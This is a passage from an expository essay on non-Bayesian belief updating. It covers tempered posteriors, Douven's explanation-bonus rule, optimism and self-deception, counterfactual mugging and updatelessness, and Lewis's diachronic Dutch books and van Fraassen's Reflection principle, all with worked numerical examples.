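| 6 heads in 10 flips | 0.583 | 0.571 | 0.533 |
| 600 heads in 1,000 flips | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.598 |

After 1,000 flips, the agent is so sure that the chance is near 0.6 that its remaining uncertainty hardly matters. The theorem doesn't cover the agent with only two hypotheses, because its credences don't concentrate on either one when the coin is fair. But the theorem covers many other misspecified models, and for these tempering can't repair the agent's predictions in large samples. The agent ends up predicting with the closest hypothesis, which is wrong, whatever power it raises the likelihood to.

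*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule that avoids this by scoring the blended prediction instead of each hypothesis separately. The rule chooses the credences that minimize the blend's loss on the data plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. Suppose the coin lands heads 5,100 times in 10,000 flips. Conditioning gives odds of 2^200 to 1 for a chance of 2/3 over a chance of 1/3. The new rule gives 2/3 a credence of about 0.53, because a blend with that weight predicts heads with probability 0.51. If one hypothesis is true, the credences still concentrate on it.

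Conditioning and tempering with a fixed power need only the present credences and the new observation, but this rule uses all the past data, so the agent has to keep its records. The agent's credence of 0.53 is also now closer to a statement about what share of the data each hypothesis describes best, and no longer means that the chance of heads is probably 2/3.

Results also depend heavily on the problem and on the method for choosing the power. In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) simulated regressions in which the model sometimes left out a predictor that mattered. SafeBayes's power approached a constant as the sample grew. Bayesian cross-validation, which picks the power that best predicts each data point from the rest, chose powers that shrank roughly as 1/n when the model was wrong, so n observations had about as much influence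 as a fixed number would, and the agent effectively stopped learning. When the model was right, the same method chose an effectively infinite power in about half of the large samples, which means ignoring the prior.

Ray and colleagues also used data on the wages of 28,155 American men in 1988. All the methods gave high powers, even after the researchers removed relevant variables from the model. SafeBayes, which can't go above 1, mostly gave values close to 1, meaning little tempering.

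Tempering did help in some applications. In *Using Statistical Mechanics to Improve Real-World Bayesian Inference* (2026), tempering with a power of 0.24 fitted experimental measurements noticeably better than conditioning did. *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (2026) examines agents that search for a system's best setting by trying one setting after another. Tempering made an overconfident search method explore more, while methods that already explored enough needed only a little tempering.

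An agent can't always learn from its data how much to temper. One proposal is to simulate new data from the tempered credences and choose the power whose simulations look most like the real data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that in some simple Gaussian models this check can't distinguish one power from another.

### Whose preference is it?

This is consistent with the theorem that an agent, judging by its own prior, expects conditioning to do best. The agent with two hypotheses is sure that the coin isn't fair. It expects conditioning to reveal the true chance and bring its log loss down to about 0.637 per flip, compared with 0.693 if it keeps its credences even. An outsider who knows that the coin is fair prefers even credences.

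Experience doesn't change this. After 5,000 heads in 10,000 flips, the agent's credences are back at 0.5 each, and it again expects a future log loss near 0.637. A coin with a 2/3 chance of heads would produce so few heads in less than one in 10^250 runs of 10,000 flips. But the result is just as improbable if the chance is 1/3, and conditioning depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities.

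*Radical Probabilism* includes a dialogue in which a defender of Bayes' rule says he doesn't mind if his method fails in a universe he is certain he isn't in. His opponent asks whether he minds if it fails in the real world, which is too large to be among his hypotheses. The defender answers that he only needs one of his hypotheses to be the best available, but the two-hypothesis agent has no such hypothesis.

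The opponent's reply gives the agent a reason only if the agent has some doubt that its prior leaves out. An agent that conditions can still have such a doubt, as *Reflective Bayesianism* argues, so it could prefer to settle on even credences. The agent's record could also prompt the doubt. It expected a log loss of 0.637 and got about 0.75, so it can see that something is wrong without knowing what.

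Keeping its credences even is worthwhile if the agent thinks the coin is about as likely to be fair as not. If one of its hypotheses is true, even credences increase its loss by about 0.057 per flip in the long run, and if the coin is fair, they reduce it by 0.059. But an agent that can assign a probability to the coin being fair has a third hypothesis, and it should use that hypothesis instead of tempering.

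### Adding the missing hypothesis

The agent loses very little by including "the coin is fair" from the start. Suppose it gives that hypothesis a credence of 0.01 and divides the rest equally between the other two hypotheses. If one of those two is true, the extra hypothesis adds at most 0.01 to the agent's total log loss, however many flips it sees. If the coin is fair and heads and tails stay level, the agent's credence in fairness passes 0.5 after about 80 flips and 0.99 after about 160. An agent that has thought of the right hypothesis does far better by including it than by using any fixed power.

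In the dialogue, the defender moves to a prior that allows every possible chance of heads. His opponent then suggests a pattern this prior leaves out, in which the coin lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, and so on. The share of heads swings between about 1/6 and 5/6, and the agent's predictions swing with it. The defender can add this pattern too, and the opponent can invent another. Demski isn't sure who would win in the end.

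A limited agent will lose sooner. To let the chance of heads depend in any way on the last 30 flips, it needs a separate chance for each of the more than a billion possible sequences. It could instead include every pattern that a computer program can produce, but then no program could do the updating exactly. In regression, Grünwald and van Ommen could similarly rule out the harmful kind of blending by adding every blend of the existing hypotheses to the set, but they consider this impractical.

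Some processes can't be among an agent's hypotheses even if the agent has unlimited computing power. Suppose a machine works out the agent's credence in heads before each flip and shows the side the agent thinks less likely, or tails if the credence is exactly 0.5. If the agent had given this machine a credence of 0.001, its total log loss could never exceed 6.91, by the same reasoning as the earlier guarantee. But the machine makes the agent lose at least 0.693 per flip, so the total passes 6.91 on or before the tenth flip. Therefore no coherent prior can give the machine any positive credence. Demski makes the same point with two ideal agents who play rock-paper-scissors and can't both predict each other. The best they can do is treat each other's moves as random.

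Often the agent hasn't thought of the right hypothesis. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues mention the disagreement between the standard model of cosmology and measurements of how fast the universe is expanding. More of the same measurements wouldn't make physicists surer of any one version of the model, because no version fits. They can give some credence to "none of the above", but they can't condition on new data in the usual way until they say how probable the data would be if it were true.

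Adding a hypothesis later is itself a non-Bayesian update, and a drastic one, because it raises a credence from zero, which conditioning, tempering and virtual evidence never do. The agent must also decide how much weight to give the data that suggested the new hypothesis. Suppose 10,000 flips give 5,000 heads. The exact sequence is more than 10^255 times as probable under a fair coin as under either of the old hypotheses. It is more probable still under the hypothesis that the coin was bound to produce exactly that sequence, but nobody should believe that hypothesis. The agent could guard against such hypotheses by giving any late addition a small credence and testing it only on new flips. For the fair coin, about 80 more flips would be enough to overcome the small starting credence.

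## Can a less accurate rule pay better?

An agent with a good prior can still want a rule that makes its beliefs less accurate. The expected-value theorem assumes that the agent makes the best use of its credences and that those credences have effects only through its choices. But people sometimes act only when they are nearly certain, whatever is at stake. They also enjoy some beliefs more than others, and they deal with people who react to how they think.

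### A bonus for the best explanation

The philosopher Igor Douven has defended rules that give extra credence to whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence. Pettigrew (2020), in *Accuracy and explanation*, discusses a test that Douven published in 2013. There are eleven coins, with chances of heads of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Someone picks one in secret and keeps tossing it. The agent starts with a credence of 1/11 in each coin, and after each toss it sets

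new credence in a coin ∝ old credence × chance of this result with that coin + bonus

The coin whose chance of heads is closest to the share of heads so far gets a bonus of 0.1. If two coins are equally close, each gets 0.05. Without the bonus, the rule is the same as conditioning. The agent can't get the same effect by favouring good explanations in its prior, because no coin is a better explanation than the others until the results come in.

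People may reason a little like this. *Probabilistic alternatives to Bayesianism* (Douven and Schupbach 2015) describes an experiment in which 26 people watched someone draw balls from one of two urns. The participants judged how well each urn explained the draws and how likely it was that the balls came from the first urn. *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning* (Douven 2020) reports that the participants' judgements about explanation helped predict their credences, even after allowing for the correct probabilities.

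The bonus makes the agent learn faster. If the coin always lands heads, an agent that conditions needs 44 heads in a row before its credence in the true hypothesis passes 0.99, while an agent that uses the bonus rule needs 19. In Douven's simulations, agents using the bonus rule also tended to pass that threshold much sooner.

The bonus agent also tends to pass 0.99 credence in a false hypothesis much sooner. A coin with a 0.9 chance of heads has a 13.5% chance of starting with 19 heads, which is enough to make the bonus agent more than 99% sure that the coin always lands heads. An agent that conditions would need 44 heads in a row to make the same mistake, and the chance of starting with that many is only 1%. Douven therefore ran a contest in which tossing stopped once one of the rules gave some coin a credence above 0.99. That rule won points if the coin was the right one and lost points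 otherwise, and on average the bonus rule did better.

Oddly, the bonus rule's credences depend on how the agent describes the evidence. Suppose the agent updates once on ten tosses, five of them heads. Conditioning gives the fair coin a credence of 0.271. The bonus rule gives it 0.998 if the agent describes the evidence as a particular sequence of heads and tails. (Pettigrew's figure of 0.975 leaves out the prior of 1/11.) If the agent describes the evidence only as "five heads in ten tosses", the bonus rule gives 0.670. The order of the tosses has no bearing on which coin it is, so the agent should get the same credence either way, as it does by conditioning.

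The rule can also give the bonus to a coin that the evidence has ruled out. Suppose the coin lands heads 24 times and then tails. The share of heads is 0.96, which is closer to 1 than to 0.9, so the bonus goes to the coin that always lands heads. The agent remains about 99.7% sure that the coin always lands heads, just after seeing it land tails. Giving the bonus to the coin that makes the whole sequence most probable would avoid this, and the agent would still need only 19 heads to pass 0.99 in the earlier example.

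Trpin and Pellert, in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Uncertain Evidential Situations*, ran a similar contest against Jeffrey conditioning, with agents that see the tosses in dim light. The bonus rule was again faster, and it was also more accurate. But their set-up puts Jeffrey conditioning at a disadvantage. At half brightness, both agents are 75% sure how each toss landed, even if the coin has looked like heads a hundred times in a row. A single tail would rule out the coin that always lands heads, so an agent that uses Jeffrey conditioning can never be more than 75% sure that it has that coin. An agent that instead treated each glimpse as virtual evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1 would have no such limit.

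### Winning most of the time

Douven also compared the accuracy of the two rules in the original contest. For each coin, he simulated 1,000 runs of 1,000 tosses and checked the agents' penalties at five points along the way. The bonus rule had the lower penalty more often than conditioning did. But its advantage was usually small, and when conditioning had the lower penalty, the difference could be large.

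Runs that start with 19 heads show how this happens. If all eleven coins are equally likely at the start, 87% of these runs come from the coin that always lands heads.

| Which coin it is | Share of these runs | Squared error, conditioning | Squared error, bonus rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always lands heads | 87% | 0.017 | 0.0001 |
| Another coin | 13% | 0.755 | 0.984 |
| Average | | 0.114 | 0.129 |

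The bonus rule is more accurate in 87% of these runs but has a higher average error. Douven suggests that an agent might reasonably care more about how often it is more accurate than about its average error. That seems hard to defend where the size of an error matters. By the same standard, a patient should take a drug that slightly relieves a headache in 87% of cases and kills in the other 13%.

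The result also depends on how we weight the coins. If we look only at runs with the coin that always lands heads, the bonus rule is clearly better. If we average the errors over all eleven coins with equal weight, we are using the agent's own prior, and conditioning must do best. If coins that always land heads are more common than that prior implies, the agent should give them a higher prior and condition.

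Pettigrew adds that it makes no difference whether the agent cares about its accuracy early or late. The expected penalty over a series of updates is a weighted sum of the expected penalties at each stage, and conditioning minimises each of them. He accepts that someone might not want to minimise expected penalties, and he relies more on the dominance argument. That argument counts against the bonus rule as it did against the half-step rule.

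### Acting only when nearly certain

A faster rule might still be worth using even if it is less accurate. A doctor who has to be 99% sure before she gives a treatment could help patients sooner if her credences rose faster.

Suppose that after each toss an agent may guess which coin is being tossed, winning 1 point if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. The coin always lands heads. If both agents wait until they are 99% sure, the bonus agent starts guessing at the 19th toss and the agent that conditions starts at the 44th, so the bonus agent finishes 25 points ahead.

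But an agent that maximises its expected points wouldn't wait that long. It would name a coin as soon as its credence in that coin rose above 0.5, which happens after six heads if it conditions. An agent that conditions and uses this threshold therefore finishes 13 points ahead of a bonus agent that waits until it is 99% sure. The bonus agent could also lower its threshold to 0.5, and would then name the coin after three heads. If someone had picked the coin at random, that answer would be wrong two thirds of the time.

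A threshold of 0.99 makes sense if a wrong answer loses 99 points. After 19 heads, the bonus agent is ready to name the coin that always lands heads, but if all eleven coins were equally likely at the start, doing so has an expected value of about −12 points. So the bonus agent should act later at these stakes, while the agent that conditions should act sooner than it did at the other stakes.

Douven argues that the right balance between speed and accuracy depends on the context, and that the size of the bonus can be adjusted to suit it. But an agent that conditions can adjust its threshold instead, so an agent that chooses by expected utility won't prefer the bonus rule unless someone else has set its threshold badly. If a committee requires 99% confidence when 50% would be enough, for example, the agent has reason to inflate its credences. Even then, it would do better than the bonus rule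 by moving its credence above 0.99 exactly when conditioning would take it above 0.5.

Gao's *Should credence be sensitive to practical factors?* defends credences that change with the stakes. In one example, you have tasted a sandwich and are 80% sure that it contains no peanuts. If the friend you are buying it for has a serious peanut allergy, your confidence drops to 70%. Someone who chooses by expected utility can stay at 80% and be just as careful by requiring more certainty before buying.

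Changing a credence when the stakes change can also lose money. Gao describes Hannah, who is 80% sure of a claim and pays $4 for a ticket worth $5 if it is true. When the stakes rise, her confidence falls to 60%, and she pays $2 for a ticket worth $5 if the claim is false. She has spent $6 on two tickets that will pay exactly $5 between them. Gao accepts that this habit falls short of ideal rationality, but thinks it serves ordinary people well overall.

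Bas van Fraassen raised a similar objection to bonus rules, which also lead to a Dutch book. Douven replies that dishonest bookmakers aren't a very pressing practical concern. In his later book, he treats avoiding Dutch books and minimising inaccuracy as only some of the virtues an update rule can have, according to the review *Igor Douven, The Art of Abduction* in the BJPS Review of Books.

### Beliefs that are pleasant to hold

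A belief can also be worth something in itself. The economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker (2005) studied people who enjoy looking forward to good outcomes. Optimism gives such people pleasure now but leads to worse decisions.

Suppose an applicant's evidence supports a credence of 0.3 that she will be offered a job. Looking forward to it gives her 2 units of pleasure times her credence. She also has to decide how hard to look for other jobs, and if she bases this decision on a credence of q, it costs her 10 × (q − 0.3)². Her total is then

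2q − 10 × (q − 0.3)²

This is 0.6 if she stays at 0.3, and reaches its maximum of 0.7 at a credence of 0.4.

If she raises her credence by 0.01, she gains 0.02 units of pleasure and loses only 0.001 through worse decisions, because results worsen only slowly at first as she moves away from the best decision. Brunnermeier and Parker show that some optimism is typically worthwhile for the same reason. If she had only two options, a little optimism might not change her choice, in which case she would lose nothing.

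The applicant can't get this benefit by conditioning because, by the martingale property, she can't expect evidence to make her more hopeful. An agent that chooses by expected utility still prefers optimism if its utility includes the pleasure of looking forward. The theorem doesn't apply because it covers only the utility that results from the applicant's choices.

However, Brunnermeier and Parker's agents start with an optimistic prior and condition on what they learn. Their updates are Bayesian relative to their own credences, but not relative to the more accurate ones used to measure the harm their optimism does.

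### Keeping a later self in the dark

Two sections ago, Ann refused free information because she might respond to it irrationally. Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti (2000) found a reason to refuse it that applies even to someone who follows Bayes' rule perfectly. It depends on impatience, which can make a person's later choices differ from the ones she would make for herself now.

Suppose a woman gives future pleasures and harms half the weight of immediate ones. Tomorrow she will have the chance to smoke, which would give her 4 units of pleasure and harm her health years later. Today both the pleasure and the harm are in the future, so she gives them the same weight and wants to smoke only if the expected harm is below 4. Tomorrow the pleasure will be immediate, so she will smoke if the expected harm is below 8.

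She thinks the harm is equally likely to be 6 or 12. The average is 9, so if she learns nothing more, she won't smoke tomorrow. She could find out which it is from a free study. If the harm is 12, she still won't smoke. If it is 6, she will, which from today's point of view leaves her 2 units worse off. Reading the study would therefore leave her 1 unit worse off on average, so she would rather not read it.

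If she had to read the study, she would prefer in advance not to believe good news fully. When the study shows that the harm is 6, conditioning lowers her credence in the higher figure from 0.5 to 0. To keep herself from smoking, she needs that credence to stay above 1/3. The half-step rule would lower it too far, to 0.25.

Her wish to avoid the study also depends on the numbers. If the harm were equally likely to be 2 or 16, the average would still be 9, but she would be glad to learn that it was 2, because today she would also want to smoke in that case. Reading the study would then be worth 1 unit.

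An agent that chooses by expected utility and always weighs the same outcomes in the same way wouldn't have this preference. By Good's theorem, free evidence never lowers such an agent's expected utility. The smoker can also solve her problem without changing her beliefs, by leaving her cigarettes at home.

### Beliefs that change the facts

In Horowitz's salamander example, your certainty about which salamander she would buy made itself true. Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, works through a similar case. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you can do it. Suppose that conditioning on this information gives you a credence of 0.5. Your chance of success is then 0.5, and your expected squared error is 0.25. With a credence of n, it is

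n × (1 − n)² + (1 − n) × n² = n × (1 − n)

This is zero if you are certain of success, and also if you are certain of failure.

The usual accuracy argument gives a different answer because it keeps the probability of success at 0.5 while comparing the credences you might adopt. Carr points out that the result isn't the accuracy you should expect from adopting a credence, so we need another explanation of why it matters. She thinks we should still condition, and give up the idea that rational belief is simply a matter of aiming at the truth. She reports that the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2013) disagrees about cases like the handstand and thinks only credences of 0 and 1 are rational.

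Greaves also describes a case where the same reasoning leads to a much less comfortable conclusion. Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. The chance that each of them will come out is 1 minus half her credence that the first child is there.

If Emily is certain that there is a child in front of her, each of the other ten has a 1/2 chance of coming out. The best she can do is to have a credence of 0.5 that each will, for a total expected squared error of 2.5. If she becomes certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out, and she can be certain of that too. Her only error is then about the first child, and her total is 1. She can therefore lower her total expected error by denying that there is a child in front of her, even though she can plainly see one.

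An agent that chooses by expected utility will still prefer such credences, as long as it counts everything that adopting a credence brings about. If each unit of squared error cost Emily $1, she would pay up to $1.50 for a pill that made her disbelieve her eyes. But Emily's case departs further from Bayes' rule than the handstand case. Once you know you will be certain of doing the handstand, conditioning on that fact also makes you certain that you will succeed. Nothing Emily knows would support denying that the child is there, so we can't describe her change of belief as conditioning on a further fact.

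### Paying after the coin lands

An agent's plans can affect what other people do, as Emily's beliefs did. In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would have paid on tails. You know all this before the toss.

A policy of paying has an expected value of

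0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

If the predictor is perfect, a policy of refusing is worth nothing. If it is right with probability r about either policy, paying is worth $5,000r − $50 and refusing is worth $5,000(1 − r), so paying is better whenever r is above 0.505.

Now suppose you know that the coin has landed tails and that paying will lose you $100 and gain you nothing. If you compare the two acts using your new credences, you will refuse. A predictor who knows that you reason this way would have paid you nothing on heads. So before the toss you would pay up to $4,950 for a way to commit yourself to paying, such as giving a friend $100 to hand over if the coin lands tails.

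The proof for conditioning doesn't cover this case, because what you would do on tails determines what you get on heads.

*Open-minded updatelessness* describes agents that choose a whole policy by its expected utility from an initial standpoint and then keep to it. Such an agent pays on tails. Despite the name "updateless", its choices still take account of how the coin landed, as a side bet shows. Suppose that after tails someone offers it, for $0.40, a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. An agent whose credence in heads was still 0.5 would buy the ticket and lose its money. An updateless agent would refuse, because a policy of buying the ticket after tails loses $0.40 half the time and never wins.

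So the updateless agent bets as if it were certain of tails, just as an agent that conditions would, but the two differ in what they count as a consequence of their choice. In ordinary problems, where choices in one case don't affect payoffs in another, the best policy also picks the act that looks best after conditioning, so the two agents act alike. Updatelessness therefore seems to be a different way of choosing acts rather than of changing beliefs.

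Before the toss, any agent that maximises expected utility in dollars prefers to pay if the coin lands tails. Once it has landed tails, the agent still prefers to pay only if it judges policies as it did before the toss or has already committed itself to paying.

### When the policy rests on a bad prior

An agent that sticks to a policy depends heavily on the prior it used to choose that policy. *Open-minded updatelessness* illustrates this with a game of Chicken in which a predictor dares or swerves, and Alice sees its move before making her own. An ordinary predictor foresees how she would respond and does whatever is best for itself, while a "crazy" one always dares.

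Say that Alice gets 1 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare. If her policy is to dare whatever she sees, an ordinary predictor will swerve. If her policy is to swerve whenever the predictor dares, it will dare. With probability p that the predictor is crazy, always daring is worth

(1 − p) × 1 − 10p = 1 − 11p

and giving way is worth −1. She should therefore commit to daring if p is below 2/11, or about 0.18.

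Suppose she commits to daring before thinking of crazy predictors, and then sees the predictor dare. If she keeps to her policy, she will crash. The essay recommends an "open-minded" version, in which she asks what prior she should have had if she had thought of crazy predictors from the start, and adopts the policy that prior favours. If that prior assigns crazy predictors a probability of 1/4, always daring is worth −1.75, so she swerves.

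An ordinary predictor can exploit this by daring to make her think of crazy predictors. She then swerves and gets −1, though this predictor would have swerved if she had refused to consider crazy ones. The essay shows that in some games no policy is both the best under her revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation. It is mainly about the risk that AI systems will rush to commit themselves before considering everything that matters.

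## Does the preference survive once the agent knows its new rule?

A predictor could exploit Alice because it knew how she would change her mind. Any agent that has settled on a non-Bayesian rule faces a similar danger. A bookmaker who knows the rule can offer the agent bets that each look fair at the time but together guarantee it a loss.

### Lewis's bets

David Lewis worked out how to do this. The philosopher Paul Teller published the proof in 1973, crediting Lewis, whose own version appeared only in 1999. The bets work against the half-step doctor, whose credence in the disease goes from 0.3 to 0.466 after a positive result and to 0.198 after a negative one. Suppose she accepts any bet that she doesn't expect to lose money on. Before the test, the bookmaker offers her two:

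- She pays 0.632 for a ticket worth 1 if the patient has the disease. If the result is negative, the sale lapses and she gets her money back.
- In a side bet on the result, she wins 0.103 if it is positive and loses 0.063 if it is negative.

Both bets are fair by her prior. Her credence in the disease given a positive result is 0.632, and the side bet balances because 0.38 × 0.103 equals 0.62 × 0.063. If the result is positive, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for 0.466, and she sells because that is what she now thinks it is worth.

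| | Positive, sick | Positive, healthy | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket bought for 0.632 | +0.368 | −0.632 | 0 |
| Ticket sold for 0.466 | −0.534 | +0.466 | 0 |
| Side bet | +0.103 | +0.103 | −0.063 |
| Total | −0.063 | −0.063 | −0.063 |

The first two bets lose her 0.166 if the result is positive, and the side bet spreads that loss over both results. In general, her loss is the probability of the evidence times the difference between the conditional credence and the one she adopts. For a doctor who conditions, that difference is zero, so she would want 0.632 for the ticket and lose nothing. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proved in 1987 that no other set of bets can guarantee such an agent a loss either, provided its credences obey the laws of probability.

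### Why a fair average isn't enough

The half-step rule has the martingale property, since the doctor's expected future credence, 0.38 × 0.466 + 0.62 × 0.198 = 0.3, equals her present one. The bookmaker can still exploit her because the property concerns only the average over all the results. He can use a ticket that lapses after a negative to bet on what she will do after a positive.

The bookmaker can exploit a rule without the property even more simply. The coarse doctor, who moves to 0.8 after a positive and 0.05 after a negative, has an expected future credence of 0.335. The bookmaker buys a ticket on the disease from her for 0.30, and sells her for 0.335 a promise to pay her tomorrow an amount equal to her credence then. Tomorrow he pays her that amount and she uses it to buy back the ticket, so she loses 0.035 whatever the result.

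Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, show how conditioning leaves the average credence unchanged. In their example, an analyst gives even odds to two hypotheses about a process. The first is that it succeeds half the time, and the second is that its chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After five successes in a row, the analyst's credence in the second hypothesis is 0.84. A sixth success has a probability of 0.80 and would raise that credence to 0.90, while a failure has a probability of 0.20 and would lower it to 0.60. The average of the two possible credences, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.84.

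They also prove that only Bayes' rule keeps this balance both overall and within every event the analyst might learn about. But they assume that the analyst already responds to those events by Bayes' rule. They deny that this is circular, but for a single disease test, one of the events is "the result is positive", so the assumption already determines what the doctor should do.

### Does a sure loss matter?

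A doctor who knows that she follows the half-step rule can foresee that if she buys the bookmaker's ticket for 0.632, she will sell it for 0.466 after a positive test. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, notes that Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher dismissed bets like Lewis's because an agent can foresee the loss and refuse the first bet. Briggs thinks that Skyrms later answered them. Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos (1990), in *Against conditionalization*, also reject conditioning as a general requirement.

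Refusing the bet protects the doctor from bookmakers but doesn't improve her treatment decisions. Her rule lost 1 unit per patient compared with conditioning in the original treatment decision, which involved no bookmaker. Lewis's bets are another decision in which the rule does badly, this time whatever the result. If she has a good reason for her rule, she can count the betting loss as one of its drawbacks. For example, if she had to accept the bookmaker's bets every time, the rule's total loss would rise from 1 unit per patient to 1.063. She would still prefer the half-step rule if exact updating took more than 1.063 units of extra effort per patient.

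In 1991 the philosopher David Christensen questioned whether a sure loss over time shows any irrationality. As Briggs reports the argument, someone who accepts a losing set of bets all at once has conflicting beliefs, but if she accepts them at different times, she may only have changed her mind. Her earlier and later beliefs need not agree any more than two people's do. Suppose two doctors share a bank account, and their credences in the disease are 0.632 and 0.466. A bookmaker could sell a ticket to the first and buy it back from the second, taking 0.166 from the account, but neither doctor would be irrational.

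Briggs replies that a person's earlier and later selves should cohere better than two strangers do, because otherwise she couldn't plan or draw conclusions. She may change her beliefs, but she shouldn't adopt a policy of changing them in ways that make no sense to her now. This seems right about the half-step doctor, who plans to adopt a probability of 0.466 while thinking a positive result supports 0.632. It is a weaker objection to someone who changes her mind for a reason she couldn't have foreseen.

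### Updates that nobody can predict

*Radical Probabilism* takes up this second kind of case. Following Richard Jeffrey, Demski points out that Lewis's bookmaker must know in advance how the agent will update. It is no surprise that someone who knows something we don't can win money from us, like the bookmaker who knew 10,000,000,019 was prime. So Lewis's argument shows only that if you know how you will update, you should plan to condition. If your evidence may leave you less than certain, the corresponding conclusion is that you should plan to use Jeffrey conditioning.

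In Demski's examples, someone might decide now that if a UFO landed in her yard, she would believe she was hallucinating. But if she saw a convincing proof that every puzzle with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, she wouldn't know what to think until she had considered it carefully. Demski calls the second kind of update fluid and holds that no single fluid update is irrational.

The bookmaker can't be sure of a profit if the doctor might end up at either 0.466 or 0.797 after a positive result and nobody can tell which. If she ends up at 0.797, she won't sell the ticket for less than that. If he buys it back at that price, she finishes 0.268 ahead, including the side bet. If he doesn't buy it back and the patient is sick, she finishes 0.471 ahead.

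However, he doesn't need to know her rule exactly. Suppose he knows only that she is stubborn, and that after a positive her credence will be at least 0.1 below 0.632. He can reduce the side bet so that she wins 0.062 or loses 0.038. She then loses at least 0.038 whatever happens. So an agent who doesn't know precisely what she will think can escape Lewis's argument only if she is also unsure in which direction she will depart from conditioning.

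An agent with fluid updates still has to respect the martingale property. The bookmaker could exploit the coarse doctor without knowing how she would react to each result. He needed to know only her present credences, including the credence she expected to have on average, and to see her new credence when she reached it. He can't exploit the mathematician testing a number for primality, because she doesn't expect the test to raise her credence on average.

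*Radical Probabilism* also requires that an agent's credence in any claim eventually settle down. If the credence never stopped swinging, a bookmaker could profit from the swings, as he could with the fair coin, even without knowing why the agent changes its mind. For Demski, the aim of each fluid update is therefore to bring the agent closer to a final answer.

The two requirements are related. A bookmaker who buys at 1/3 or less and sells at 2/3 or more makes at least 1/3 on each swing. At worst, he ends with one worthless ticket that cost him at most 1/3. If the agent's credences have the martingale property at every stage, it expects him to make zero profit on average, so it must expect at most one completed swing on average, however long the process lasts. The mathematician Joseph Doob proved a general version of this result. The agent that had ruled out a fair coin conditioned correctly,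 so it too expected at most one swing, but it would typically have about 20 in the first 10,000 flips. Its credences had the martingale property under its own prior but failed to settle because that prior was wrong about the coin.

### Trusting a later self

If the doctor thinks she is equally likely to end up at 0.466 or 0.797 after a positive test, her average credence is 0.632. But if which one she ends up at is unrelated to the patient, she is no better off than the earlier doctor who tossed a coin to choose her credence. She has reason to welcome the variation only if she thinks she will tend to end up with a higher credence when the patient is sick.

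In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection, which requires this sort of trust in all cases:

P(A | my later credence in A will be r) = r

An agent that obeys Reflection also has the martingale property, but the reverse isn't true. If the half-step doctor knows her rule, she knows that she will have a credence of 0.466 in the disease if and only if the result is positive. Her current credence in the disease, conditional on her later credence being 0.466, is therefore 0.632.

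Van Fraassen defended Reflection with Lewis's bets, replacing the test result with the agent's later credence. The trouble is that Reflection often gives terrible advice. Briggs collects six kinds of counterexample, including these:

- A drug called LSQ makes people 99% sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. Reflection tells someone who is about to take it to be 99% sure already. (The example is Christensen's.)
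- You are eating spaghetti. You know that you will later forget this dinner and remember only that you have spaghetti 10% of the time. Reflection tells you to be 10% sure of what is on your plate.

Suppose a woman thinks there is an even chance that she will take the drug LSQ, and her credence that she can fly is 0.001 whether or not she takes it. She sells a ticket that pays 1 if she can fly for 0.001, and the sale is cancelled if she doesn't take the drug. If she does take it, she buys the ticket back for 0.99. A side bet at even odds on whether she takes the drug spreads the loss, so she loses about 0.49 in either case. Yet she seems right to trust her present credence more than her drugged one.

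Briggs concludes that Lewis's bets reveal incoherence, while van Fraassen's reveal only self-doubt, which may be justified. To tell these apart, we hold fixed the bets that an agent's actual credences support and ask how they would turn out in other possible situations. Suppose the woman doesn't take the drug. Her actual credences support the original sale and the side bet, but not the purchase at 0.99. If she had taken the drug, the sale and the side bet would have left her ahead, so they don't lose in every possible situation. She loses in practice because the drug would also change which bets she accepts.

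The half-step doctor fails the test only because we also assume that she can't mistake her evidence. Under that assumption, once she has read a negative result, we consider only situations in which the result is negative. If we could also consider situations in which it is positive, the first two bets might leave her ahead too.

Briggs keeps a weaker version of Reflection. You should trust your later credence fully if you are certain that you will condition and that what you learn will be true. Otherwise, you should correct for the error you expect:

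P(A | my later credence in A will be r) = r − D

Here D is how far you expect r to exceed the credence your evidence will support. In one of Briggs's examples, you are 90% sure that a magician knows how a fair coin landed, and you know he will make you certain of one outcome whether or not he knows. If he is guessing, he still has an even chance of being right. So, supposing he will make you certain of heads, your credence in heads should be 0.95, and D is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05.

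For the half-step doctor after a positive result, D is −0.166. Once she knows her rule, she can treat her credence like the reading on an instrument that shows 0.466 when it should show 0.632. She may have reason not to correct it, because doing so takes effort or because she can't be trusted to do it, but she can't regard 0.466 as her best estimate of the patient's chance of being sick.

The mathematician can't correct her credence this way, because she doesn't know what she will think after running the test. Beforehand, she can decide only whether to trust the test.

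Whether an agent should trust her later credence depends on how she sees the change. In an example from Briggs, an agnostic is considering attending a university where she thinks she would come to have a 90% credence that God exists. If she thinks the university would ruin her standards of evidence, she should ignore this prediction. If she thinks it would teach her to notice genuine evidence that she now misses, she should trust her later credence. If she expects a bit of both, she should make a partial correction.

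### When the bookmaker makes mistakes

Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, separates conditioning from Reflection differently. Van Fraassen's bets work only if the bookmaker always knows the agent's new credence. If the woman takes LSQ and the bookmaker doesn't realise it, he won't sell her back the ticket on flying, and she will finish about 0.50 ahead.

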